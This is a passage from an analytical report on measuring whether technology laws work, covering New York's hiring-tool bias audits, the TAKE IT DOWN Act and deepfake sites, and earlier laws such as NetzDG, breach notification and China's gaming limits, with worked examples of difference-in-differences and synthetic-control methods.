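The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits, the agency declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators when no one has complained. Those two steps would have done the most to uncover employers that publish nothing.

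The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the FTC, and WilmerHale reports that the agency now has a research and analytics division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws. But so far most of the initiatives WilmerHale lists concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and it is unclear how much has changed for Local Law 144.

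If enforcement becomes stricter, researchers could learn something about null compliance by checking the same 391 employers again. If they found, say, 150 audits instead of 18, and the use of hiring software had not risen similarly, that would suggest that many of the employers had been subject to the law all along.

### Bias outside the software

An audit of a hiring tool covers one part of the hiring process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, using filters and keywords they choose. They then pick a shortlist from the results, and an employer makes the final choice. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

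Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists showed a different pattern when broken down by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
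| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in the better jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. People over 55 made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data, either because the agency failed to reach them or because someone had removed them from the records. A New York audit would not reveal their absence, since it covers only sex and race.

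Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. This argument mixes two separate faults in the audit. The audit averages results across types of job, which New York could fix by requiring a separate ratio for each type. It also covers only the tool. In Barcelona, staff kept no record of the keywords they used or their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist, and even a perfect audit of TalentClue would miss bias from those choices.

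The disparities do not prove discrimination. The data don't include candidates' skills or experience, and 24 percent of records are missing gender. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the staff and differences between candidates.

### Why none of this shows whether discrimination fell

The compliance studies have no data on discrimination from before July 2023 and no control group. The audits began with the law and come only from employers that chose to publish them. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor.

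Comparing two audits of the same tool from different years would not show whether the law reduced bias either. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women on shortlists fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. If Barcelona had passed a bias-audit law in 2019, anyone who simply compared the two years would have attributed the drop to the law.

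### The case that the law was worth having

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that much of its effect may be invisible. An employer that pays for an audit, sees a ratio of 0.6 and replaces the tool has helped its applicants, even if it never publishes anything. Auditors' accounts of unpublished audits show that some employers did get unfavorable results they might not otherwise have looked for. An employer that knows about a disparity also has a reason to act, because keeping the tool could look terrible in court. On this view, the number of improved tools could be much larger than the 18 published audits.

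Nobody has documented how often employers did this. Fear of lawsuits also gives employers a reason not to commission an audit at all, since without one they have no damaging number to explain. Auditors' client records could largely settle which response was more common.

The law also produced information, because it gave Gerchick and colleagues 116 audits to examine. Without them, legislators might have learned about pooled ratios and missing data only after copying the same design elsewhere. They now have alternatives. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that draws on laws such as New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so testing could help an employer in court, whereas a published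 audit in New York may be a liability. Illinois has gone further than either. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions.

These benefits are real, but they go to legislators and to applicants in other states. They don't show that anyone in New York had a fairer chance of getting a job.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could test the law with pairs of invented applications, the same method they could use to test better auditing. They would need results from before and after the law, inside and outside the city. They could then subtract the change elsewhere from the change in New York, a method called difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented.

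| Gap in invitation rates between white and Black applicants | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 4.0 points | 2.5 points | −1.5 |
| Other cities | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | −1.0 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −0.5 |

The gap fell by 1.5 points in New York, but it also fell by 1 point in other cities, so 0.5 points is a better estimate of the law's effect than the full 1.5. This assumes that, without the law, the gap would have fallen as much in New York as in the other cities.

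It is too late to run a new experiment on how employers treated applicants before the law, but an earlier one provides part of a baseline. Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021, and Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the results. The experiment ended before the city passed the law, so employers had not begun to prepare for it. Researchers could now send similar applications to the same companies.

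The main weakness of this baseline is its small size. If about a quarter of applications led to an invitation, a new study would need roughly 235,000 applications, half of them from before the law, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points. Sending both members of a pair to the same vacancy would reduce that number somewhat. The earlier experiment covered the whole country, so only some of its applications went to jobs in New York City. If 4,000 did, the estimate of the city's original gap would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point effect. Much of the experiment also took place during the pandemic, which may have affected hiring in New York differently from hiring elsewhere.

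A national employer that replaces its software because of a New York audit will probably replace it in Chicago too, which makes the two cities harder to compare. Researchers could reduce this problem by concentrating on employers that hire in only one city. They also can't easily get fictitious applicants past a tool like that of pymetrics, because somebody would have to play the games.

For such tools, suppliers' records would be more useful. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a sample of 1,000 real applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939 of the applicants. With similar access, researchers could run the same applicants through the versions of a supplier's software that New York employers used before and after the law, so any change in the impact ratio would have to come from the software. Versions that the supplier built for employers elsewhere could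 serve as the control group.

Suppliers have little reason to hand over old models that may be biased, but the city might obtain some records. Its commissioner has subpoena power, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Tests of old software would be inexpensive, but they would not cover recruiters' decisions.

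## The US deepfake law and what would have happened without it

Of the four main test cases, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act seems to have a published study that estimates what would have happened without the law. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that after the House of Representatives passed the Act in April 2025, activity in the deepfake sections of three large websites rose above their estimate of what it would have been otherwise. The law may have deterred nobody, but the rise could also have come from people moving to these sites from one that had closed, or from deepfakes growing more popular for other reasons.

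### When harm moves

Comparing places with and without a law can make harm seem to have ended when it has only moved. Here is an invented example of a difference-in-differences estimate.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place with the law | 50 harms | 40 harms | −10 |
| Place without the law | 50 harms | 60 harms | +10 |
| Estimated effect | | | −20 |

If harm would have risen to 60 in both places without the law, the estimate is right and the law prevented 20 harms.

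But suppose harm would have stayed at 50 in both places, and the law only led offenders to commit ten of their offences in the other place. The counts would again be 40 and 60. The total would be 100 both before and after, so the law would have prevented nothing, yet the estimate would still be −20. Each harm that moves counts twice, once as a fall in the first place and once as a rise in the second:

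estimate = −(harms prevented + 2 × harms moved)

A mixture of the two fits the same figures.

| Harm in each place if there were no law | Harms prevented | Harms moved | Counts after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 and 60 |
| 55 | 10 | 5 | 40 and 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 and 60 |

Data from a third place that offenders can't move to would show which row is right. If harm there also rose to 60, no harm moved between the first two places. If it stayed at 50, all of the apparent benefit was displacement. Such a place may exist for burglary, but anyone can post a picture to a foreign website as easily as a domestic one. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead looked at places the harm might move to.

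### Building a comparison from other categories

Pornography forums sort posts into categories, and a law on deepfakes should have little effect on most of the non-deepfake categories. The researchers used these to estimate how the deepfake categories would have developed without the law. A single category rarely grows in the same way as a deepfake category, so they used a weighted mix of categories, called a synthetic control.

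Suppose a deepfake category has 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a law. Over the same weeks, a second category grows fast and a third stays steady. Adding one quarter of the second category's weekly posts to three quarters of the third's exactly matches the deepfake category's counts.

| Week | Deepfakes | Growing category | Steady category | Mix (¼ and ¾) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 120 | 100 |
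| 2 | 110 | 80 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4, after the law | 170 | 160 | 120 | 130 |

In week 4 the mix predicts 130 posts and the deepfake category has 170, so the estimated effect is 40 extra posts. In a real study, software chooses the weights using data from many weeks and categories. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The estimate is right only if the law doesn't affect the comparison categories and the mix would have kept matching the deepfake category without the law.

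A gap can also appear by chance. Researchers test how easily this happens with placebo tests, in which they pretend the law applied to each comparison category in turn and calculate the gap. Some categories are harder to match than others, so researchers divide the average squared gap after the law by the average squared gap before it. A category that differed from its mix by 5 posts every week before the law and by 40 after it has a ratio of 1,600/25, or 64. If the deepfake category has the largest ratio of 27 categories, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, because a category picked at random would come first that often. With ten categories, the p-value can't fall below 0.10, however large the effect.

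### What happened on three websites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025. They treated two events as one. The first was the House vote on 28 April 2025, which made the law nearly certain because President Trump had indicated he would sign it. The second was the shutdown a week later of MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, which blamed the loss of a "critical service provider". Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the vote.

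One of the three websites was 4chan, an anonymous message board. In its Adult Requests section, people asked strangers to find or make sexual images. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1 percent as requests for synthetic images of real people, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

The researchers don't name the other two sites, because publicity could bring them more visitors. Website A has a section for fakes of adults who are well known enough to meet its rules. On Website B, users choose their own tags, and the study covered "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The study counted a contributor as newly active if they posted after two months without posting.

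| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
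| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week during the study, so a gap of 737 is very large. The gap for Website B's AI tag is about a ninth of its weekly average.

The last two rows show no significant change, and the "Fakes" result deserves more attention than the paper's conclusions give it. Users apply that tag to images altered to look like somebody else, which is close to what the Act prohibits. The "AI-generated" tag can also cover pictures of people who don't exist, which the Act doesn't prohibit. A boom in that kind of AI pornography could therefore have produced the increase on Website B. The researchers also warn that some users may have dropped the "Fakes" or "Celebrities" tag and posted the same material under another one.

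The figures for 4chan have a similar weakness. The researchers classified opening posts but counted all posts, including replies, so longer conversations could account for some of the rise.

### Other events in the same months

Chance alone is unlikely to have put a category from each of the three sites at the top of its placebo test. The cause of the increases is much less clear, because the House vote was one of many relevant events in the study period.

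| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, announces enforcement of new duties on illegal content |
| 16 March | UK deadline for websites to assess their risks |
| 14–25 April | 4chan is offline after an incident |
| 23 April | CivitAI, a major AI image platform, adjusts its policies |
| 28 April | The House passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| 5 May | MrDeepfakes closes |
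| 19 May | The president signs the Act, and the criminal ban begins |
| 10 June | Ofcom opens an investigation of 4chan |
| 30 September | The study's data end |

On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio of squared gaps after the event to those before it rose from 79 to 635. This suggests that the break came in March, since the synthetic control fitted very closely until then.

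The researchers say that users may have anticipated the US law, or that the British rules may have affected the site, and that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The British rules could plausibly have sent people from sites that were becoming stricter to Website A, which doesn't seem to honour any removal requests. Either way, the increase began before the House voted and before MrDeepfakes closed. The new date shows that the increase was real, but it weakens the argument that the two events in the study caused it.

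The 4chan result depends on a comparison with the weeks just before the site went offline. All its boards were down for 11 days and came back three days before the vote. The synthetic control should allow for this if users returned to every board at the same pace, but people with unanswered requests may have returned faster than people who came to look at cartoons. A backlog of requests probably wouldn't have lasted until September. The p-value of 0.10 also doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper marks it as significant because 0.10 was the lowest value possible with ten boards, but that limit makes the test weak and doesn't justify relaxing the threshold. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) dates the investigation to 10 June, which is also within the period after the vote.

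The Act may also have affected the comparison categories, because it covers real intimate images as well as fakes, and the comparison categories on Website B include "Voyeur", "Upskirt" and "Downblouse". If fear of the law reduced posts in those categories, the synthetic control would be too low and the estimated rise in deepfakes too high.

AI tools are probably a bigger problem. A new image model that makes convincing fakes easier to produce will increase posts in a deepfake section but have little effect on a section about feet or vintage photographs. Matching the categories on past growth accounts for steady progress in AI but not for a sudden improvement. The gap on each site is therefore the sum of several effects. On Website A, for example, 500 posts a week might have come from people who left other sites and 400 from better tools, while the law deterred 163. The gap would be 500 +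 400 − 163 = 737, even though the law had reduced the number of deepfakes. These three numbers are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out.

### Whether deepfakes moved or multiplied

Surviving sites would be expected to gain when a competitor closes. If people simply moved to the other sites, the total would stay the same, and if some gave up instead, it would fall. To measure the change in the total, researchers would have to subtract what MrDeepfakes lost from what the other sites gained, but the study has no weekly data from MrDeepfakes.

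Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reply that activity grew overall. They say each of the three sites recorded more activity during the study than MrDeepfakes had in seven years, and that five of their seven measures grew faster than other categories on the same sites. The first comparison does not show growth, because the sites could have been larger than MrDeepfakes all along.

Their figures do support the reply in another way, because migration from MrDeepfakes probably explains only part of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in an earlier count, or about 134 a week over seven years. Even at five times that rate in its last months, it would not have had enough posts to account for the increase on Website A alone. Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors over 23 weeks than expected (111 × 23), while MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in the earlier count. However,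 the 2,560 may include some people twice, and visitors who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may have begun to post elsewhere.

This makes the title's claim that deepfake pornography is "resilient" fairly convincing, in the sense that posting didn't collapse after a major site closed and a federal ban became law. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' claim that the Act's passage caused an increase on 4chan and Website B. If most of the new posts didn't come from MrDeepfakes, and the rise on Website A began in March, better AI tools explain the increase at least as well. The Act could still have had a moderate deterrent effect that the increase obscured.

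The number of posts is also a surrogate for harm, because it doesn't show how many victims or viewers there were. MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes. If its viewers didn't follow its contributors to other sites, its closure could have reduced the number of people who saw each fake even as the number of fakes rose. The researchers believe the audience grew too, because requests did, but they didn't measure views.

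The study's dates limit it more than any of these problems. The data cover the vote and the first 19 weeks of the criminal ban, before anyone had been convicted under it. They end more than seven months before 19 May 2026, when platforms first had to remove images within 48 hours, so the study provides no evidence about the part of the law that applies to platforms.

A removal duty may also do little on the sites in the sample. Website A offers no way to request a removal, and its hosting records point to Belize. Threads on 4chan often disappear before anyone could process a request. Website B does seem to respond to removal requests. Instagram is much more likely than these sites to obey US law, but the study has no data from it or any similar platform.

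### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC enforces the removal duty, but it doesn't seem to have sued any company for breaking it. In May, it warned 12 nudify companies that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though its letter said this was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In late September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

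Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report a sexual deepfake on 15 of them. The exception was Apple's App Store, which had no dedicated form. Some of the other forms were hard to use. On Bluesky, for instance, a victim needed an account and had to look under "Adult content". Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, found that ads for paid removal services could push the platforms' free forms down the search results.

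Indicator's check shows only that forms existed, which is the first step of compliance. It does not show whether anyone read the requests or deleted the images. Nobody seems to have published a test of removals since the duty began, such as a repeat of the 2024 experiment on X. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months, so comparing its removals before and after 19 May would be a poor way to measure the law's effect.

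Platforms hold the best data on removals. On the day the duty began, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to include requests under the Act in their transparency reports. To be useful for research, these reports would need to give the number of requests, the share granted and the time each removal took, preferably with the same figures for 2025. They would also need to cover mistakes, because Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for wrongful removals all push platforms to delete whatever people report. Pfefferkorn also expects less enforcement against platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X. If so, researchers could compare platforms that expect enforcement with those that don't, although X differs from its rivals in many other ways.

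Prosecutors have been more active than the FTC. In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Strahler had also stalked and threatened several women and produced obscene images of children, so a man who makes one fake of a colleague would expect a much lighter sentence. The case is too recent to have affected any published data, but it could change how seriously people take the ban.

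The Act also lets prosecutors seize property used in the crime. They first used this power against websites in June, when they took over the addresses of CFake and SOCFake. French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, with 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

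Researchers could measure displacement by comparing these figures with traffic estimates for similar websites in the weeks around the seizure. If those sites together gained 4 million monthly views, CFake's audience moved to them. If they gained 1 million, three quarters of the viewing had stopped, or had moved to private channels that the estimates don't cover. The seizure is easier to study than the vote of April 2025 because it had a precise date and hit only one site. French police also arrested a suspected administrator that week, so the result would show the combined effect of the arrest and the seizure.

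The effect of the removal duty itself will be harder to study, because so much else happened at about the same time. Dutch authorities took Motherless, one of the sites Strahler had used, offline in May. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that New York prosecutors had seized sites with fake sexual images of 1,200 people. If there are fewer deepfakes online in late 2026 than in early 2026, researchers will have to work out how much of the drop came from these actions and how much from the 48-hour rule.

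4chan's Adult Requests board also closed in May, which ends one of the three data series in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study. *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, an analysis by Open Measures with the American Sunlight Project, found that after the closure, users of 4chan's Technology board talked more about AI image tools and shared guides to running them at home. It found more than 36,000 posts containing at least one of 41 terms about AI images between 20 May and 8 September. These posts increased in late June and peaked in early August.

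This looks like displacement, but the search terms also match harmless conversations, and the published chart starts after the removal duty took effect, leaving no earlier weeks for comparison. New AI models could also have caused the peaks. Some users in these threads said they wanted to make sexual fakes. If they now keep the results on their own computers, the women in the pictures are probably better off than if the pictures were on a public board, though the women may not know the pictures exist and couldn't request their removal. A study of public posts alone would count all such cases as prevented.

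A partial baseline exists for websites that specialise in these images. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale identified 88 sites that were hosting them in February and March, before the removal duty began. Cole (2026) describes in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* how they traced the companies that supply these sites with hosting, email and other services, the largest of which was Cloudflare. Researchers could revisit the 88 sites and count how many still operate and how many remove a picture on request. They would also need to search for new sites, because old websites often disappear anyway, and a study that followed only the original 88 could find a decline even if the total was growing.

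### Fewer places without a law

The criminal ban has applied in every US state since May 2025, so no state can serve as a control group for it. Most states already had their own laws. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* described Michigan as the 48th state to enact one and said that only New Mexico and Missouri had neither a law nor a pending bill. Such counts depend on what qualifies as a deepfake law. Wisconsin's law protects only minors, and according to Cole's report on the Strahler case, Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes.

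The federal ban is harder to evaluate because it changed less in states that already punished the same conduct. Researchers could still make a weaker comparison between states. If the federal ban deters people, harm should have fallen more in New Mexico and Missouri, where deepfakes were previously legal, than in states such as Michigan, which already punished them. However, New Mexico and Missouri have only about 2.5 percent of the US population, and researchers would need victim surveys from before May 2025.

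The years before the federal ban may be more useful. States passed their laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that already had a law with those that didn't yet, ending the comparison in May 2025. This would work for harms that victims report in their own state, such as fakes that pupils make of classmates, but not for celebrity deepfakes on an international website, which people in every state can see and post.

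The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state takedown laws in force, according to the National Law Review, but some politicians want Congress to override state AI laws more generally. If Congress replaced them with one national standard, every state would come under the same rule on the same day, as with the deepfake ban, and researchers would have to look abroad for a control group. If Congress only blocked new state laws, researchers could still compare states that already have AI laws with states that don't, but no state could try out a promising new idea.

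If Congress struck down state laws and put nothing in their place, the repeal would be a natural experiment. Researchers could check whether harm rose more in states that lost a law than in states that never had one. But companies may keep the removal systems they built under a law, or the hiring tools they adopted to replace biased ones, so harm could stay low after the repeal even if the law had been effective.

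### Comparisons with Europe

The EU could serve as a control group for the 48-hour deadline. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images, whereas new rules in the US and the UK do. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of them, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women.

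The 50 members counted as "linked" fall into overlapping groups. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time of the search. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudify tool. For 37, a search engine still listed a page about them on such a site, but the researchers couldn't find any content, and some of those pages may never have had any. A follow-up study should report the eight separately, because a change in how search engines list old pages could alter the total even if no images were added or removed.

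Researchers could run the same search every few months for members of the US Congress and the European Parliament. If the 48-hour rule works, the number of images still online should fall for American politicians relative to European ones. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since a platform that speeds up removals for Americans may do so for everyone. Many of the images are on small foreign sites that may ignore both US and EU law. The EU banned nudify apps on 2 December 2026, so from then on the two groups differ in more than the removal deadline.

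The EU's ban also allows a comparison between countries, because app stores offer different apps in each. Nudify apps are still easy to find. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a *Wired* investigation that found more than 400 apps people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Sherman, who campaigns against the apps, also cites a $3.9 billion estimate of Apple's and Google's revenue from them. That figure is a poor measure of nudifying, because it includes revenue from apps such as Grok that people use for many other purposes.

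A researcher could take a fixed list of such apps and check each month how many are available in EU stores and in stores elsewhere. Suppose the number fell from 400 to 100 in the EU and from 400 to 300 in Canada. The estimated effect of the ban would be −300 − (−100), or 200 fewer apps. This would measure compliance, and the remaining apps might gain the users of those that left.

### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

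Minnesota has gone further than other states by regulating the tools. Its law, HF 1606, prohibits the owner of a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person (*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, 2026). xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of nudify apps and of xAI, thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad.

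If the courts let the law stand, it will create a natural experiment in which researchers can compare Minnesota with the 49 other states. With a synthetic control made from the other states, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/50, or 0.02, low enough to be informative. Finding an outcome to measure would be difficult. The best is probably the share of school pupils who say that somebody made a fake nude of them in the past year. If the ban cut that share from 2 to 1 percent in Minnesota while it stayed at 2 percent elsewhere, researchers would need to survey about 5,400 pupils in each of four groups (Minnesota and other states, before and after the ban) for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Without a survey from before the ban, they could compare only the levels afterwards.

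The comparison would also fail if companies removed the feature in every state. If they block it only for users in Minnesota, a teenager there can still reach it with software that hides their location. The law also exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill to use, so some people may switch to more complicated software. A survey of pupils would include the victims of people who do either.

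## What studies of earlier internet laws found

The deepfake ban and the 48-hour removal rule are too recent for anyone to know their full effects. Older internet laws have been in force long enough for researchers to measure what happened afterward. Several work like AI rules, by making platforms delete content, making companies disclose failures or keeping children off a service. Few studies of these laws measured harm itself.

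### Hate speech and attacks on refugees

Among earlier laws, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) comes closest to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty. From January 2018, social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete hateful posts promptly, generally within 24 hours of a user's report.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied whether the law reduced attacks on refugees. The law took effect in every German town at once, so no town could serve as a control. But it should have had a larger effect in towns where more people had been reading hateful posts. They measured this exposure by the number of residents who followed the far-right AfD party's Facebook page, the main venue for anti-refugee content, and compared changes in attacks across 4,466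 municipalities from 2016 to 2019.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured the law's effect on 10,080 incidents listed by two non-profit organisations, which took about three quarters of them from police data. Most were damage to refugees' homes, and 1,693 were assaults. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, the law reduced incidents by 1 percent. The fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The researchers conclude that the law worked partly by making it harder to organise an attack online.

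The refugee crisis was already fading, and attacks had peaked in early 2016. Even without the law, attacks might have fallen more in towns with many AfD followers because those towns had more attacks to begin with. But attacks in towns with high and low exposure followed similar trends before the law, and the result held after adjustment for the AfD's vote share, the number of refugees and general use of social media. The evidence is therefore fairly good, though weaker than a randomized experiment would have provided.

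A second estimate is much larger. The researchers compared Germany with a synthetic control built from 21 other countries and found 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people, or about 250 a year. One percent of the anti-refugee incidents would be only about 25 a year. Both figures can be right, because a comparison between towns misses any benefit that all towns shared, and the national figure covers hate crimes against every group. But the national comparison is weaker. Germany took in more than 1.3 million refugees in 2015 and 2016, and a mix of countries that didn't may not show how its hate crime would have changed without the law. The German figures also cover only violent crimes, to exclude online offences that people may have reported because of the law, whereas the other countries' figures cover whatever they reported to an international body.

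The study also measured a surrogate, the "toxicity" of tweets that mention refugees, as scored by a Google program. Toxicity fell by 19 percent among the users who had been most toxic before the law and by 5 percent among AfD followers. Twitter supplied only tweets that still existed, so part of the fall came from deleted tweets rather than from users becoming more polite.

If hateful users had moved to a small network that the law did not cover, tweets would have become less hateful while the hatred continued elsewhere. Counting attacks avoids this problem, because the data include an arson attack on a refugee home wherever the attackers planned it. People in general also did not leave the regulated platforms, which gained about 8 percent more users relative to other websites and other countries.

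It is less clear whether these laws harmed free speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no increase in talk of censorship on Twitter, but they had no count of lawful posts that platforms deleted by mistake, and they say a full assessment would have to include any damage to free speech. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort debate and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead.

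A removal rule for deepfakes is harder to evaluate than NetzDG, because the police recorded the violence that hateful posts led to, but there are no official statistics on the number of victims of fake nudes. NetzDG also covered only big companies that wanted to stay in Germany, unlike many of the sites that host deepfakes.

### Letters about stolen data

When hackers steal a company's customer records, US state laws require the company to tell the customers. California's law took effect in 2003, and other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. The theory, as with New York City's bias audits, was that fear of embarrassment would make companies more careful. Customers could also act on the warning, for example by closing an account.

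Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, measured identity theft by complaints to the FTC. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, summarized their result for 2002 to 2007 as an average reduction of just 2 percent, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) added two more years of data in the published version and found a statistically significant reduction of 6.1 percent. Legislators who asked whether the laws worked would therefore have received different answers in 2008 and 2011.

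The increase partly reflects greater statistical power, since more states had adopted laws and each had been in force for longer. But the estimate tripled with two more years of data, so it may change again with ten. The laws were never likely to have a much larger effect, because corporate breaches caused at most 35 percent of the identity thefts with a known cause. In the rest, criminals got the data from stolen wallets, dishonest relatives and other sources that the laws don't cover.

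The true benefit may be larger than 6.1 percent because a letter about a breach prompts some people to check their accounts, discover a theft and complain to the FTC, which raises the number of reported thefts. The estimate would also miss some of the benefit because a national retailer is likely to improve its security in every state at once, including states without a notification law.

Researchers still disagree about whether data breach notification laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled", two decades after the first such law. An average effect also hides differences between the laws. A later study by Aniket Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, sorts them by whether companies must also notify regulators, who can sue, and how likely harm must be before a company has to tell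 anyone. Every state now has such a law, so no state is left to serve as a control group for a new study.

Among AI rules, Colorado's notices of automated decisions are the most similar, because they also go to the person affected. SB 53's incident reports go to the state, so the public can't act on them unless someone publishes them. The FTC receives hundreds of thousands of identity theft complaints a year, while California may receive only a handful of reports from frontier developers. A 6 percent effect was hard to find among that many complaints and would be impossible to find among a handful of reports.

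### Limits on children's gaming

In November 2019, China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rule reduced heavy play, defined as at least four hours a day on six days a week. Unity, whose software many mobile games run on, gave them records of more than 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion profiles, covering August 2019 to January 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Researchers find China's game time limits ineffective in reducing excessive play*.

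Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any increase smaller than a doubling, so they concluded only that they saw no reduction, not that the rule had increased heavy play. A check on the stricter 2021 rule, which allows three hours a week, had a similar result.

The records don't show players' ages, and most players are adults. Suppose children made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule stopped all of them. Heavy play would fall by 20 percent if adults played as much as before, and adults' heavy play would have had to grow by more than 40 percent in a few months to produce the increase in the data. So the rule almost certainly didn't end heavy play by children. But if it stopped only one in ten of those children, total heavy play would fall by 2 percent, and a popular new game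 for adults could easily offset that.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, studied adolescents and found that most obeyed the 2021 rule and that all kinds of players, not just heavy ones, spent less time on games. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since a fall among adolescents can be hidden in a total that consists mostly of adults. Unity's records also include play that adolescents have reason to hide from a researcher, such as a boy's use of his grandmother's account.

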